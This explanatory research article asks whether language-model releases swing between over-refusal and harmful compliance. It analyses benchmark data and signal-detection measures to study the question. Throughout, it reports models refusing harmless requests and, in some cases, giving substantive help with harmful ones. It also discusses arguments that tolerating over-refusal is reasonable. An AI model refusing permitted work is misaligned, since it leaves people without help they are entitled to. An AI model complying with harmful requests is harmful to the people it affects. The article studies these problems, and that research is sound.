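# Are swings between over-refusal and harmful compliance shrinking across generations of language models?

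## What are refusal swings, and why does it matter whether they shrink?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to refuse some requests, because a model that follows every instruction will also follow malicious ones. This training can fail through over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, or harmful compliance, which is giving substantive help with a harmful one. Correcting either error has often made the other worse, and some developers have made a model stricter and then more lenient, or the reverse.

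A refusal swing is a change in refusal behaviour from one release to the next that reverses the direction of the previous change. If the swings shrink across generations, developers may be converging on a stable level of refusal. Otherwise, each new release is liable to err about as much as the last, but in the opposite direction.

### Two opposite errors

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, built a test around requests that look alike and differ in what they ask for. One is how to kill a Python process. Python is a programming language, and to kill a process is to stop a running program, so the request is harmless and a refusal is an over-refusal. Its counterpart is how to kill a person, and a model that gives instructions for that has complied harmfully. (Some researchers prefer the name under-refusal for this error, as in *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take spoken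 questions.)

Other cases are less clear. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-refusal as withholding a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible, a definition it draws from several developers' own documents. Its borderline example, which comes from OpenAI, is a shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to look out for them. By this definition, a model should answer, even though a shoplifter could use the same information. Anyone who compiles a test has to make such judgments in advance for each prompt.

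The share of all requests that a model refuses is a poor summary of its caution, because it doesn't show which requests the model refused. XSTest, for example, has 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. A careful model would refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. A model that refuses at random might refuse 111 harmless requests and 89 harmful ones. Both would refuse 200 of the 450 requests, or 44%, but the careful model would make no errors, while the random one would refuse 111 harmless requests and comply with 111 harmful ones.

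A test also needs both harmless and harmful requests. A model that answers everything never over-refuses, so Röttger and colleagues added harmful prompts to catch such models. Harmful prompts alone would not be enough either, because a useless model that refuses everything would pass. A model can also make both errors. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that one model, Airavata, often refused harmless prompts and still helped with many harmful ones.

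### How a refusal benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers can run on many models. One for refusals begins with two lists of prompts, harmless and harmful. The researchers send each prompt to a model and save the response. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, then labels each response as a refusal or an answer. Counting the labels gives two error rates:

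- over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts
- harmful-compliance rate = harmful prompts answered with substantive help ÷ all harmful prompts

Because the prompts stay the same, researchers can give them to a model and its successor and compare the rates, provided the judge and test conditions have not changed.

The prompts are written by people or by language models. Röttger and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, each a single English sentence, and sorted the harmless ones into ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time") and violence in video games. Cui and colleagues used models to produce 80,000 harmless prompts. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each one into several that sound risky but are not. Three other models decided by majority vote whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. Cui and colleagues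 then selected about 1,000 especially hard prompts that leading models of the time had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

Refusal rates on such a test differ from those in everyday use. Cui and colleagues point out that ordinary prompts, sampled at random, produce very few refusals, so benchmarks use prompts near the boundary between safe and harmful requests, where mistakes are more likely. A model that refuses a third of a hard set may refuse almost nothing that most of its users type.

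It is hard to judge whether a response is a refusal. A keyword rule that counts any response beginning with "I'm sorry" as a refusal is cheap and fast, but in tests by Röttger and colleagues it misclassified a sympathetic GPT-4 answer about disposing of a dead hamster because the answer opened with condolences. Human judges are more accurate but cost more. Many responses are also neither clean refusals nor clean answers. A model may warn that killing time is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport, which Röttger and colleagues label a partial refusal. It may also offer alternatives without answering the question, which the judge in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts as an indirect refusal.

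A model can engage with a request on the harmful list without helping, for example by correcting the false premise behind it. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore gave their judges three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Only unsafe compliance counts as harmful, so a model's harmful compliance rate is not simply 100% minus its refusal rate. Cui and colleagues, who used the simpler division between refusal and compliance, concede that refusal is "a false binary".

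### Releases, and the ways to change what a model refuses

Developers often replace their models. A model line is a series of successive models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 at 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Comparisons within a line don't mean much unless the models are roughly the same size, because large and small models of the same generation can differ widely in how often they refuse.

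A snapshot is one dated version of a model. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5-turbo in snapshots numbered 0301 and 0613, both from 2023, and 0125, from 2024. Refusals can change between snapshots while the product name stays the same, so careful testers record both the name and the snapshot.

Developers can retrain a model to change when it refuses. In one common method, the model answers many prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the version that *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes for harmless prompts, one scoring model gives higher scores to helpful answers, a second checks whether the response is a refusal, and the average of the two scores is the reward.

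The usual explanation for the link between over-refusal and harmful compliance is that what a model learns from some prompts spreads to others. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse more harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. The research institute Ai2 gives the example of a model that refuses a question about how to break into the car detailing business, as though it were about breaking into cars. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models react to words like "killing" rather than to the whole sentence because those words appeared mostly in dangerous contexts during safety training. They could not check this because the developers had not published the training data.

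A system prompt, the set of standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, is quicker because changing it requires no training. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a system prompt that stressed safety, and Röttger and colleagues found that the same model refused fewer harmless requests without it. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be helpful and safe, and all four then refused more of the harmful prompts and more of the harmless ones.

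Finally, a developer can put a separate filter around the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, on everything users send to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a request, another Claude model may answer instead. Loosening or tightening such a filter changes what users get without changing the model.

These layers make it less obvious what a benchmark measures. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave, covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and other safeguards. Cui and colleagues tested every model without a system prompt, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but their results may not match what users of the finished chatbot experience.

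### Correction and overcorrection

A refusal swing begins when people complain that a model refuses harmless requests or that it complies with harmful ones. The developer corrects that error, the opposite error grows, and complaints about that one follow. Complaints about over-refusal tend to come from users, who experience it directly. A person who received help with a fraud has no reason to report it, so harmful compliance more often comes to light through researchers, journalists and legislators.

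In 2023, Röttger and colleagues helped bring about corrections in both directions. An early version of their paper described Llama 2's over-refusals, and Meta, which had also faced other criticism, withdrew the model's system prompt. They also told Mistral about dangerous answers from its 7-billion-parameter model. Mistral soon offered a variant with a protective system prompt, which answered far fewer harmful requests but began to refuse harmless ones, including a question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film.

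A swing requires a change of direction, such as a line of models becoming more lenient and then stricter again. Successive snapshots of GPT-3.5-turbo refused fewer and fewer harmless prompts, and Cui and colleagues observed that this improvement seemed to involve answering more harmful ones. The snapshots traded one error for the other, but they did not swing, because they kept moving towards leniency.

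OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described something closer to a full swing in October 2025. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI would now relax the restrictions in most cases. The company still faced pressure to be stricter. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that a US senator, Josh Hawley, was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. Altman gave no refusal rates, so his account shows the direction of the changes but not their size. Part of the relaxation, allowing erotica for verified adults, was also a deliberate change in what OpenAI wanted its product to do rather than the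 correction of an error.

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 went through a similar sequence in 2026. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it meant to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that a filter flags by mistake. After users complained, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives for a while as the company adapted the classifiers to new threats. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Constantin (2026) then reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. The filters became stricter for coding and looser for biology, so whether this counts as a swing depends on whether one looks at each subject separately or at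 the average over all of them.

### Why people ask whether the swings are shrinking

Few developers expect to get refusals right at the first attempt. OpenAI describes its approach as iterative deployment, in which it releases models, learns from how people use them and from public criticism, and revises its rules. If this works, each correction should overshoot by less than the one before. A lasting fall in the size of the swings is called damping, and distinguishing it from luck takes several reversals within one model line.

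Swings can persist for reasons other than a failure to learn. A developer may change its refusal policy, the rules on what a model should decline, between releases. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow instructions except in certain categories, where they should either refuse or give a safe form of answer. The company revises the document as new products and abilities appear, and it admits that training may lag behind the text. A model might therefore swing back and forth because the policy did. Swings can also shrink without the result being good, since a developer could settle on a model that refuses too much. That choice can be rational. Röttger and colleagues remark that over-refusal "does not obviously cause harm itself", and they think it reasonable for many applications to tolerate some of it in exchange for a model that is much safer on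 harmful requests.

Whether refusal swings shrink matters beyond refusals because anyone who hopes to manage AI by releasing systems, watching for problems and fixing them is counting on errors to get smaller with successive fixes. Refusals are an unusually good test of this because there have been many releases, the errors can be counted, and critics are quick to complain about errors in either direction. If the swings are shrinking because developers have learned from earlier mistakes, that is some evidence for relying on trial and error elsewhere. This evidence is limited, because refusal errors are easy to see and developers can easily try again, which may not be true of more serious AI failures.

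## What would count as damping, and how many releases would show it?

Shrinking swings are one of several patterns that a line of models could follow. Suppose that a developer wants its model to refuse 45% of a fixed set of borderline prompts, and that the current model refuses 85% of them. The next three releases might go any of these ways:

| Pattern | Share refused in four successive releases | Changes, in points |
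|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 85%, 65%, 55%, 50% | −20, −10, −5 |
| One-off correction | 85%, 45%, 45%, 45% | −40, 0, 0 |
| Constant swings | 85%, 5%, 85%, 5% | −80, +80, −80 |
| Shrinking swings | 85%, 25%, 55%, 40% | −60, +30, −15 |

Only the last pattern is damping. Changes also get smaller in the steady trend, so an analyst who records their size but not their direction could mistake that trend for damping. The difference matters because a model line that never reverses direction offers no evidence about whether its developer is learning to overcorrect less. A one-off correction can also look like damping if small random changes follow it.

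### A simple feedback model

A single rule can produce all four patterns. It is a simplified illustration made up for this purpose, not a theory that anyone has tested on real developers. Count a model's distance from the target as positive if the model is too strict and negative if it is too lenient. Then:

next distance = (1 − k) × current distance + noise

Here k is the strength of the correction, and the noise covers everything that makes a release land somewhere other than where the correction alone would have put it. Without noise, the outcome depends on k:

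- Between 0 and 1, each release removes part of the error, and the line approaches the target without overshooting.
- At exactly 1, one release removes the whole error.
- Between 1 and 2, each release overshoots but lands closer to the target than the one before, so the swings shrink.
- At exactly 2, each release lands as far away on the other side, and the swings stay the same size.
- Above 2, each release lands farther away, and the swings grow.

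The rows of the table use values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5, in that order. With k = 1.5, a model that is 40 points too strict gets a correction of 60 points, which leaves its successor 20 points too lenient. A correction of 30 points then leaves the next model 10 points too strict, and one of 15 leaves the last 5 points too lenient. The distances are 40, −20, 10 and −5, and the swings are 60, 30 and 15. (The first change counts as a swing only if the line had been getting stricter before it.)

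Each swing is half the size of the one before, so the amplitude ratio, the size of a swing divided by the size of the previous swing, is 0.5. This ratio is the simplest measure of damping. If it stays below 1, the swings are shrinking. In the model, the ratio is k − 1 when k is above 1.

Engineers use a similar measure for machines that overshoot a setting, such as a heater controlled by a thermostat. Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications* defines the decay ratio as the ratio between two consecutive peaks in the error, and gives one quarter as the traditional value. In the example, the line is too strict by 40 points and later by 10, also a ratio of one quarter.

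To calculate the error, however, an analyst has to know the target, and outsiders rarely know what refusal rate a developer intended. The textbook *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* describes disturbances for which engineers must instead use the differences between peaks and valleys. Swings in refusal rates are such differences, so an analyst can calculate the amplitude ratio without knowing the target.

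Another standard measure is the logarithmic decrement, the natural logarithm of the ratio between neighbouring peaks. It would be about 1.39 in the example. Any two neighbouring peaks of an ideal spring should give the same answer, according to *EN4*, Brown University's course notes on vibration. There is no reason to expect this of a line of language models, because a developer can change its training methods between releases, and k would change with them. One pair of swings is therefore a poor guide to the next.

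### Why swings might stop shrinking

Even a developer that corrects its errors well will miss its target by a few points, and those misses keep the swings from shrinking to zero. Statisticians call the feedback rule a first-order autoregressive process. Such a process is stable only if its coefficient is between −1 and 1, according to the course notes *Autoregressive Models*, which include a simulation with a coefficient of −0.8 (equivalent to k = 1.8).

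*Autoregressive Processes* derives the variation that remains in the long run. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and k is 1.5, the changes between releases settle at a standard deviation of 10 points. Swings of 60, 30 and 15 points would therefore be followed by irregular changes of around 10 points, rather than by swings of 7.5, 4 and 2. With k = 1, the standard deviation would settle at about 7 points. An analyst who looked only at the later releases would find no damping, although the developer had already achieved most of the damping it could.

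Some of the remaining variation may come from the corrections themselves. The Deming Institute describes a demonstration devised by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which a person drops a marble through a funnel onto a target and may move the funnel between drops. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* lists the results. The system is stable if the funnel stays in place. It is also stable if the person moves the funnel from its last position to make up for each miss, but the marbles scatter more widely. If the person instead measures each correction from the original target, the system "explodes". This last rule is the feedback model with k = 2, where noise turns constant swings into growing ones. A developer that retrained its model after every burst of complaints, including those caused by chance, could keep the swings going in the same way.

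A change in the target refusal rate can restart swings that had nearly died out. Suppose the latest model in the example refuses 40% of the prompts, and the developer now wants 60% refused instead of 45%, perhaps because its refusal policy has changed. The model is now 20 points too lenient. With k still at 1.5, the next two releases refuse 70% and 55%, and the full series of swings is 60, 30, 15, 30 and 15. The fourth swing is twice the size of the third, even though the developer corrects its errors exactly as it did before.

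### How many swings are enough?

Swings in a short series can shrink by chance. If the amplitudes come in random order, the probability that m of them fall steadily is 1/m!, because m different values can occur in m! orders and only one of those is a steady fall. For two swings the probability is 1/2, so a smaller second swing doesn't show damping. For three it is 1/6, so a steady fall is weak evidence. For four it is 1/24, or about 4%, just under the conventional 5% threshold.

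Four swings need at least six releases, because each swing must reverse the change before it, which means five changes in all. Six releases are enough only if every release after the second reverses direction. A model line with six releases and only two reversals has only two swings to compare.

The calculation matches the Mann-Kendall test, a standard test for trends that counts how many pairs of values in a series rise and how many fall. According to PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US national laboratory, the test needs at least four values. It also allows for imperfect order, which is useful for noisy data. Five swings that fall steadily except for one neighbouring pair are as convincing as four in perfect order, because 5 of the 120 possible orders of five swings are at least that good, and 5/120 equals the 1/24 for four swings.

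These probabilities assume that the swings would come in random order without damping. Two common practices break that assumption. One is starting the series at a notorious release. If people chose Llama 2 as the starting point because it refused so much, the swings after it would probably be smaller even if nothing had improved, since an extreme result is usually partly luck. The other is searching through many model lines and reporting the best. Among 24 lines with four swings each, we would expect one to have each swing smaller than the last by chance.

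Noise also creates apparent swings. If three successive releases differ only by chance, the second is equally likely to have the highest, lowest or intermediate score, so the scores will seem to reverse direction two times in three. A bad measurement of one release also distorts the changes just before and after it, in opposite directions.

### Pooling several lines

Few lines have six comparable releases, but shorter ones could be combined. If four independent lines each have two swings, the probability that the second swing is smaller in all four by chance is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. With five lines, it is 1/32.

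In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide data on which to try this. They tested three generations each of four lines of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks, one adapted from XSTest. For that one, they asked each model a yes-or-no question about refusal and scored the answers against labels derived from the type of prompt. The scores therefore measure how accurately the models answered the question, not how often they refused.

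| Line | Scores in three generations | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 51.6, 65.2, 74.7 | +13.6 | +9.5 |
| Qwen | 74.2, 65.5, 63.7 | −8.7 | −1.8 |
| Mistral | 73.5, 70.2, 70.6 | −3.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemma | 64.2, 77.8, 77.0 | +13.6 | −0.8 |

The second change is smaller in all four lines, but it would be wrong to call this damping because Yi and Qwen never reversed direction, and the reversals in Mistral and Gemma were smaller than one point. Fan and colleagues estimated that, across all five benchmarks, scores would change by an average of 2.2 points between generations even if the models stayed the same. The actual average was 8.0 points, so most of the change was probably real, but reversals of 0.4 and 0.8 points could easily be noise.

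Pooling also overstates the evidence if the lines are not independent. Developers face the same news stories and laws, use the same public benchmarks and borrow one another's training methods. If a scandal made every developer stricter one year and a backlash made them all more lenient the next, all four lines would swing together. The chance that the second swing was smaller in all four lines would then be closer to 1/2 than to 1/16.

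There is some indirect evidence that models resemble one another in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Neither result is about refusals, but both suggest that recent model lines may be less independent than older ones.

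### How large must a swing be?

A benchmark has a limited number of prompts, so its scores carry sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a refusal rate of 10% on 600 prompts, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. The difference between two models' rates includes the error in both, so its standard error is √2 × 1.2, or about 1.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±3.4 points. With XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the margin would be ±5.3 points.

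The same margin applies to comparing the sizes of two neighbouring swings. If over-refusal goes from 12% to 8% and back up to 11%, the swings are 4 and 3 points. The 1-point difference between them is also the difference between the first and third releases, because the middle release cancels out. To show that the second swing was smaller, the analyst has to show that 11% is really below 12%, and 600 prompts are far too few for that, though swings of 60 and 30 points would be easy to tell apart.

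The margin of ±3.4 points assumes that the two models' results are independent samples. If both models answered the same prompts, this margin is usually too wide, because the models often refuse the same ones. Miller recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt for this reason. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many benchmarks the standard error of this paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score, which would reduce the margin to ±2.4 points. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results can reduce it further.

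*RefusalBench* (2026) compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology research prompts, running each prompt five times per version. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable. When the answers to each prompt were decided by majority vote, version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. If each of those 23 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them being new refusals would be about one in 8 million. The paired comparison clearly detected a tightening, but a swing would also require a loosening, which neither step showed.

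Other problems make the margin too narrow. Many OR-Bench prompts are variations on the same original, so they give less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an analysis by Messing that found typical standard errors to be 40–60% too small. If that were true of the ±3.4 points, the real margin would be between about ±5.7 and ±8.5. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, in which researchers test the same model twice and measure the gap between the results. A swing no larger than that gap should not count.

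### Missing releases

An analyst can also miss a swing by not testing every release. In the line that refused 85%, 25%, 55% and 40%, skipping the second release leaves 85%, 55% and 40%, which looks like a steady trend towards leniency. In the line with constant swings, someone who tested every second release would record 85% each time and conclude that nothing had changed.

Refusal swings can reverse with every release, so a series has to include every release to rule them out. A series that skips releases can miss a swing, a problem called undersampling. The early GPT-3.5-turbo results, for example, skip a snapshot that OpenAI released in November 2023.

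Testing every named release may still not be enough. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The study found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

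## Has the model become more discerning, or only more or less cautious?

A model may refuse fewer harmless requests because it has become better at telling them from harmful ones, or because it now refuses less of everything. A developer who only makes the model more lenient may have to reverse the change in the next release. Improving the model's ability to tell requests apart can reduce both over-refusal and harmful compliance, so that change doesn't need to be reversed.

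Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates changes in discernment from changes in caution. It has also settled similar puzzles in other fields. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), radiologists were disturbed to learn in 1949 that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some radiologists were readier than others to report disease, regardless of their skill at reading X-rays.

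### Separation and threshold

Applied to refusals, the theory supposes that each request looks more or less harmful to the model, and that the model refuses when this apparent harmfulness exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests tend to look worse than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so a threshold at any level will produce some errors. A refused harmful request is a hit, and a refused harmless one is a false alarm. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and FA is the share of harmless requests refused (the over-refusal rate), then:

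d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The separation, d′, is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. The refusal threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. At c = 0, the model refuses harmless requests at the same rate as it fails to refuse harmful ones, and a lower c means the model refuses more of both kinds of request. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. The model that refused XSTest's prompts at random, 44% of each kind, has a d′ of 0.

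Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the two groups overlap less, which means a higher d′. But a higher d′ does not guarantee that both errors fall, because c may also change.

### The same swing at four levels of separation

Suppose a developer's threshold swings from −0.5 to +0.5, from strict to lenient. The effect on over-refusal depends on how well the model separates the two kinds of request (the numbers are invented, but they follow from the formulas):

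| Separation (d′) | Over-refusal at c = −0.5 | Over-refusal at c = +0.5 | Size of the swing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 34 |
| 2 | 31% | 7% | 24 |
| 3 | 16% | 2.3% | 14 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6 |

Errors on harmful requests follow the same pattern in reverse. At a d′ of 1, the share the model fails to refuse rises from 16% to 50%, and at a d′ of 4 it rises from 0.6% to 6.7%. An analyst who compared only the error rates at the top and bottom of the table would conclude that the swings had shrunk by more than four fifths, even though the developer's setting moved just as far in both cases.

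If d′ rises during the swings, the error rates become even harder to interpret. Suppose four releases have a d′ of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a threshold that alternates between −0.5 and +0.5. Over-refusal falls from 50% to 7%, rises to 16%, then falls to 0.6%. The changes are −43, +9 and −15 points, although the threshold moved by one unit each time. The increase in d′ adds to each fall in over-refusal and offsets part of each rise, so the loosenings look much larger than the tightening between them.

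### Do the errors or the threshold matter more?

The case for judging by errors rather than by the threshold is that errors affect people directly. A user notices when the model refuses a reasonable question, and a fraud victim suffers when it answers a harmful one. If both errors have become rare, the product has improved, whether or not the developer has settled on a threshold. At a d′ of 4, a moving threshold also isn't good evidence that the developer has failed to learn, because every threshold between −0.5 and +0.5 produces few errors and few complaints, and the developer has little reason to keep it fixed.

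But developers are converging on a stable level of refusal only if their changes to the setting are shrinking. If errors shrink because d′ has risen, the developer has built a more discerning model but hasn't necessarily learned how far to correct. That matters where d′ is low, as it probably is for difficult requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) compared four models' predictions of whether they would refuse each of 300 requests with what they then did. The d′ of the predictions fell by 40–75% on requests that a model refused only some of the time. This measures how well models predict their own refusals, not how well they choose what to refuse, but refusals are also likely to be least discerning near the boundary. If a model had a d′ of 4 on everyday requests and 1 on borderline ones, most users would barely notice a one-unit swing in the setting, while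 people with borderline requests would see refusals go from 50% to 16% and back.

Falling error rates are enough to show that users are better off, but the changes in c must also shrink before we can conclude that developers have learned by trial and error where to put the threshold.

### System prompts mostly move the threshold

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that c and d′ often don't move together, which makes the distinction between them useful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They also had three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to explicit rules with a fallback for uncertain cases.

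The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, raising c from 0.30 to 0.55 would cut over-refusal from about 7% to 4% and increase the share of harmful requests not refused from about 18% to 26%. Clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

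Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the size of these effects with partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for. Partial η² for prompt family was 0.29 for c (caution) and 0.08 for d′ (discernment), while for choice of model it was above 0.9 for both. A new model can therefore differ from its predecessor in discernment as well as caution, and by far more than a new system prompt would normally achieve. When Meta withdrew Llama 2's system prompt, it probably changed mainly the model's caution.

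Prompts can sometimes also improve separation. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a detailed policy on when not to act. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold c fell from 0.85 to 0.24 and separation, d′, rose from 1.49 to 1.90. However, the researchers wrote the policy knowing exactly what kinds of case their test contained, and a developer preparing for unknown users cannot know this. The same policy moved Claude Opus 4.7's threshold, which was already near neutral, too far.

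### A new generation can move it too

AgentAbstain tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, hold back when they should. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, one task is sound and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as contradictory instructions or a failed tool. An agent abstains if it explicitly declines or asks for clarification. Abstaining on the changed task is a hit, and abstaining on the sound one is a false alarm. Few of the tasks resemble the harmful requests in a refusal benchmark.

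Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, c, which measures the tendency to act, rose from 0.49 to 0.76, while d′, which measures discernment, hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32). The 95% interval for the rise in c was 0.14 to 0.41, so the rise was probably not due to chance. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on the sound tasks but fell from 52% to 43% on those the model should have declined. Liu and colleagues think training that rewards action would produce this pattern. This is the clearest case so far of a new generation becoming less cautious without becoming more discerning, but it covers only one change of generation.

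They also tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 line:

| Model | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 1.78 |

The only fall in c, from 0.19 to 0.12, is smaller than the margin of error on either value (about ±0.11), so c shows no clear swing. It doesn't look settled either, since the largest change came last. The step to GPT-5.5 also shows why a higher d′ need not reduce both kinds of error. The table implies that unnecessary abstentions fell from about 21% to 9% but missed abstentions rose from about 29% to 34%, because the model had become readier to act as well as more discerning.

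Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found an even larger difference between two releases of the same size. Their test asks whether using a certain tool is wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and scores the case for it from −3 to 3. The correct boundary is 0. One release of Mistral-Small-24B was reluctant to say yes, with a threshold of 2.18, and a later one was too ready, at −1.10. (These values are on a different scale from c.)

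The same researchers then retrained four models to act more readily. This moved the models' threshold for acting without a significant change in their sensitivity, the equivalent of d′, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity, and accuracy on unseen questions in the same test rose by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over to the other benchmarks. If refusals work the same way, developers will find it easier to change how cautious a model is than how discerning it is, and corrections will tend to overshoot, leaving models too cautious or not cautious enough.

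### A blank image can move it as far

The refusal threshold also depends on things unrelated to a developer's intentions. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench to 17 open models that accept both text and images. They sent each request once on its own and once with a plain white image attached. Some models had a reasoning mode that could be turned on or off, which made 22 settings.

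The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 more lenient. The largest shifts in c were a fall of 0.76 and a rise of 0.95, close to the full swing in the invented example. In the 14 settings where refusals of both kinds of request clearly changed, both rose or both fell. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image, but neutral text of the same length mostly did not. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why some models became stricter and others more lenient.

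Two of their results show that similar shifts in c can change error rates by very different amounts. The image lowered c by 0.73 in Qwen3-VL-2B and by 0.69 in Gemma-3-12B. Over-refusal rose from 40% to 74% in the Qwen model, but only from 4.5% to 15.6% in the Gemma model. The Gemma model started with better separation and a more lenient threshold, so fewer harmless requests were close enough to the threshold for the shift to affect them.

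The average shift, in either direction, was 0.42, which is larger than the change between the two DeepSeek generations. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, and Zhang and colleagues studied fairly small models without the filters used in commercial products. Still, a tester who changed the form of the input between releases could record a swing that the developer did not cause.

### How far to trust d′ and c

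Both formulas assume that apparent harmfulness follows a bell curve for each kind of request, and that the two curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if the widths differ, d′ will change with the threshold even when the overlap stays the same. They add that one cannot test the assumption with yes-or-no responses alone. Most refusal benchmarks record only those responses.

There is reason to doubt that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions. Equal widths would give a slope of 1 on a standard plot, but the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between about 0.5 and 0.85. These results don't show what the slope would be for refusals, but unequal widths could seriously distort d′. If the curve for harmful requests is 1.6 times as wide as the one for harmless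 requests (a slope of 0.625) and their averages are two units apart, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 units above the harmless average raises the calculated d′ from 1.44 to 1.81. The model appears more discerning when it has only become more lenient. One safeguard, which Zhang and colleagues used, is to check refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately. If both fall, the threshold has probably moved, whatever the widths.

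The formulas also fail when a model refuses all or none of the requests on a list, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. The result depends on the length of the lists. A model that makes no mistakes on 250 harmless and 600 harmful requests gets a d′ of 6.0 and a c of −0.13. The same perfect performance on 20 harmless and 8 harmful requests gives a d′ of 3.6 and a c of +0.19, so the model seems to have changed from slightly strict to slightly lenient. For models that make almost no errors, c is therefore a poor measure of the developer's setting, and the problem gets worse as more models approach perfect scores.

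Small samples are a particular problem for the newest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests but, because of the cost, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. When they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, d′ changed, but prompts still affected c more than d′.

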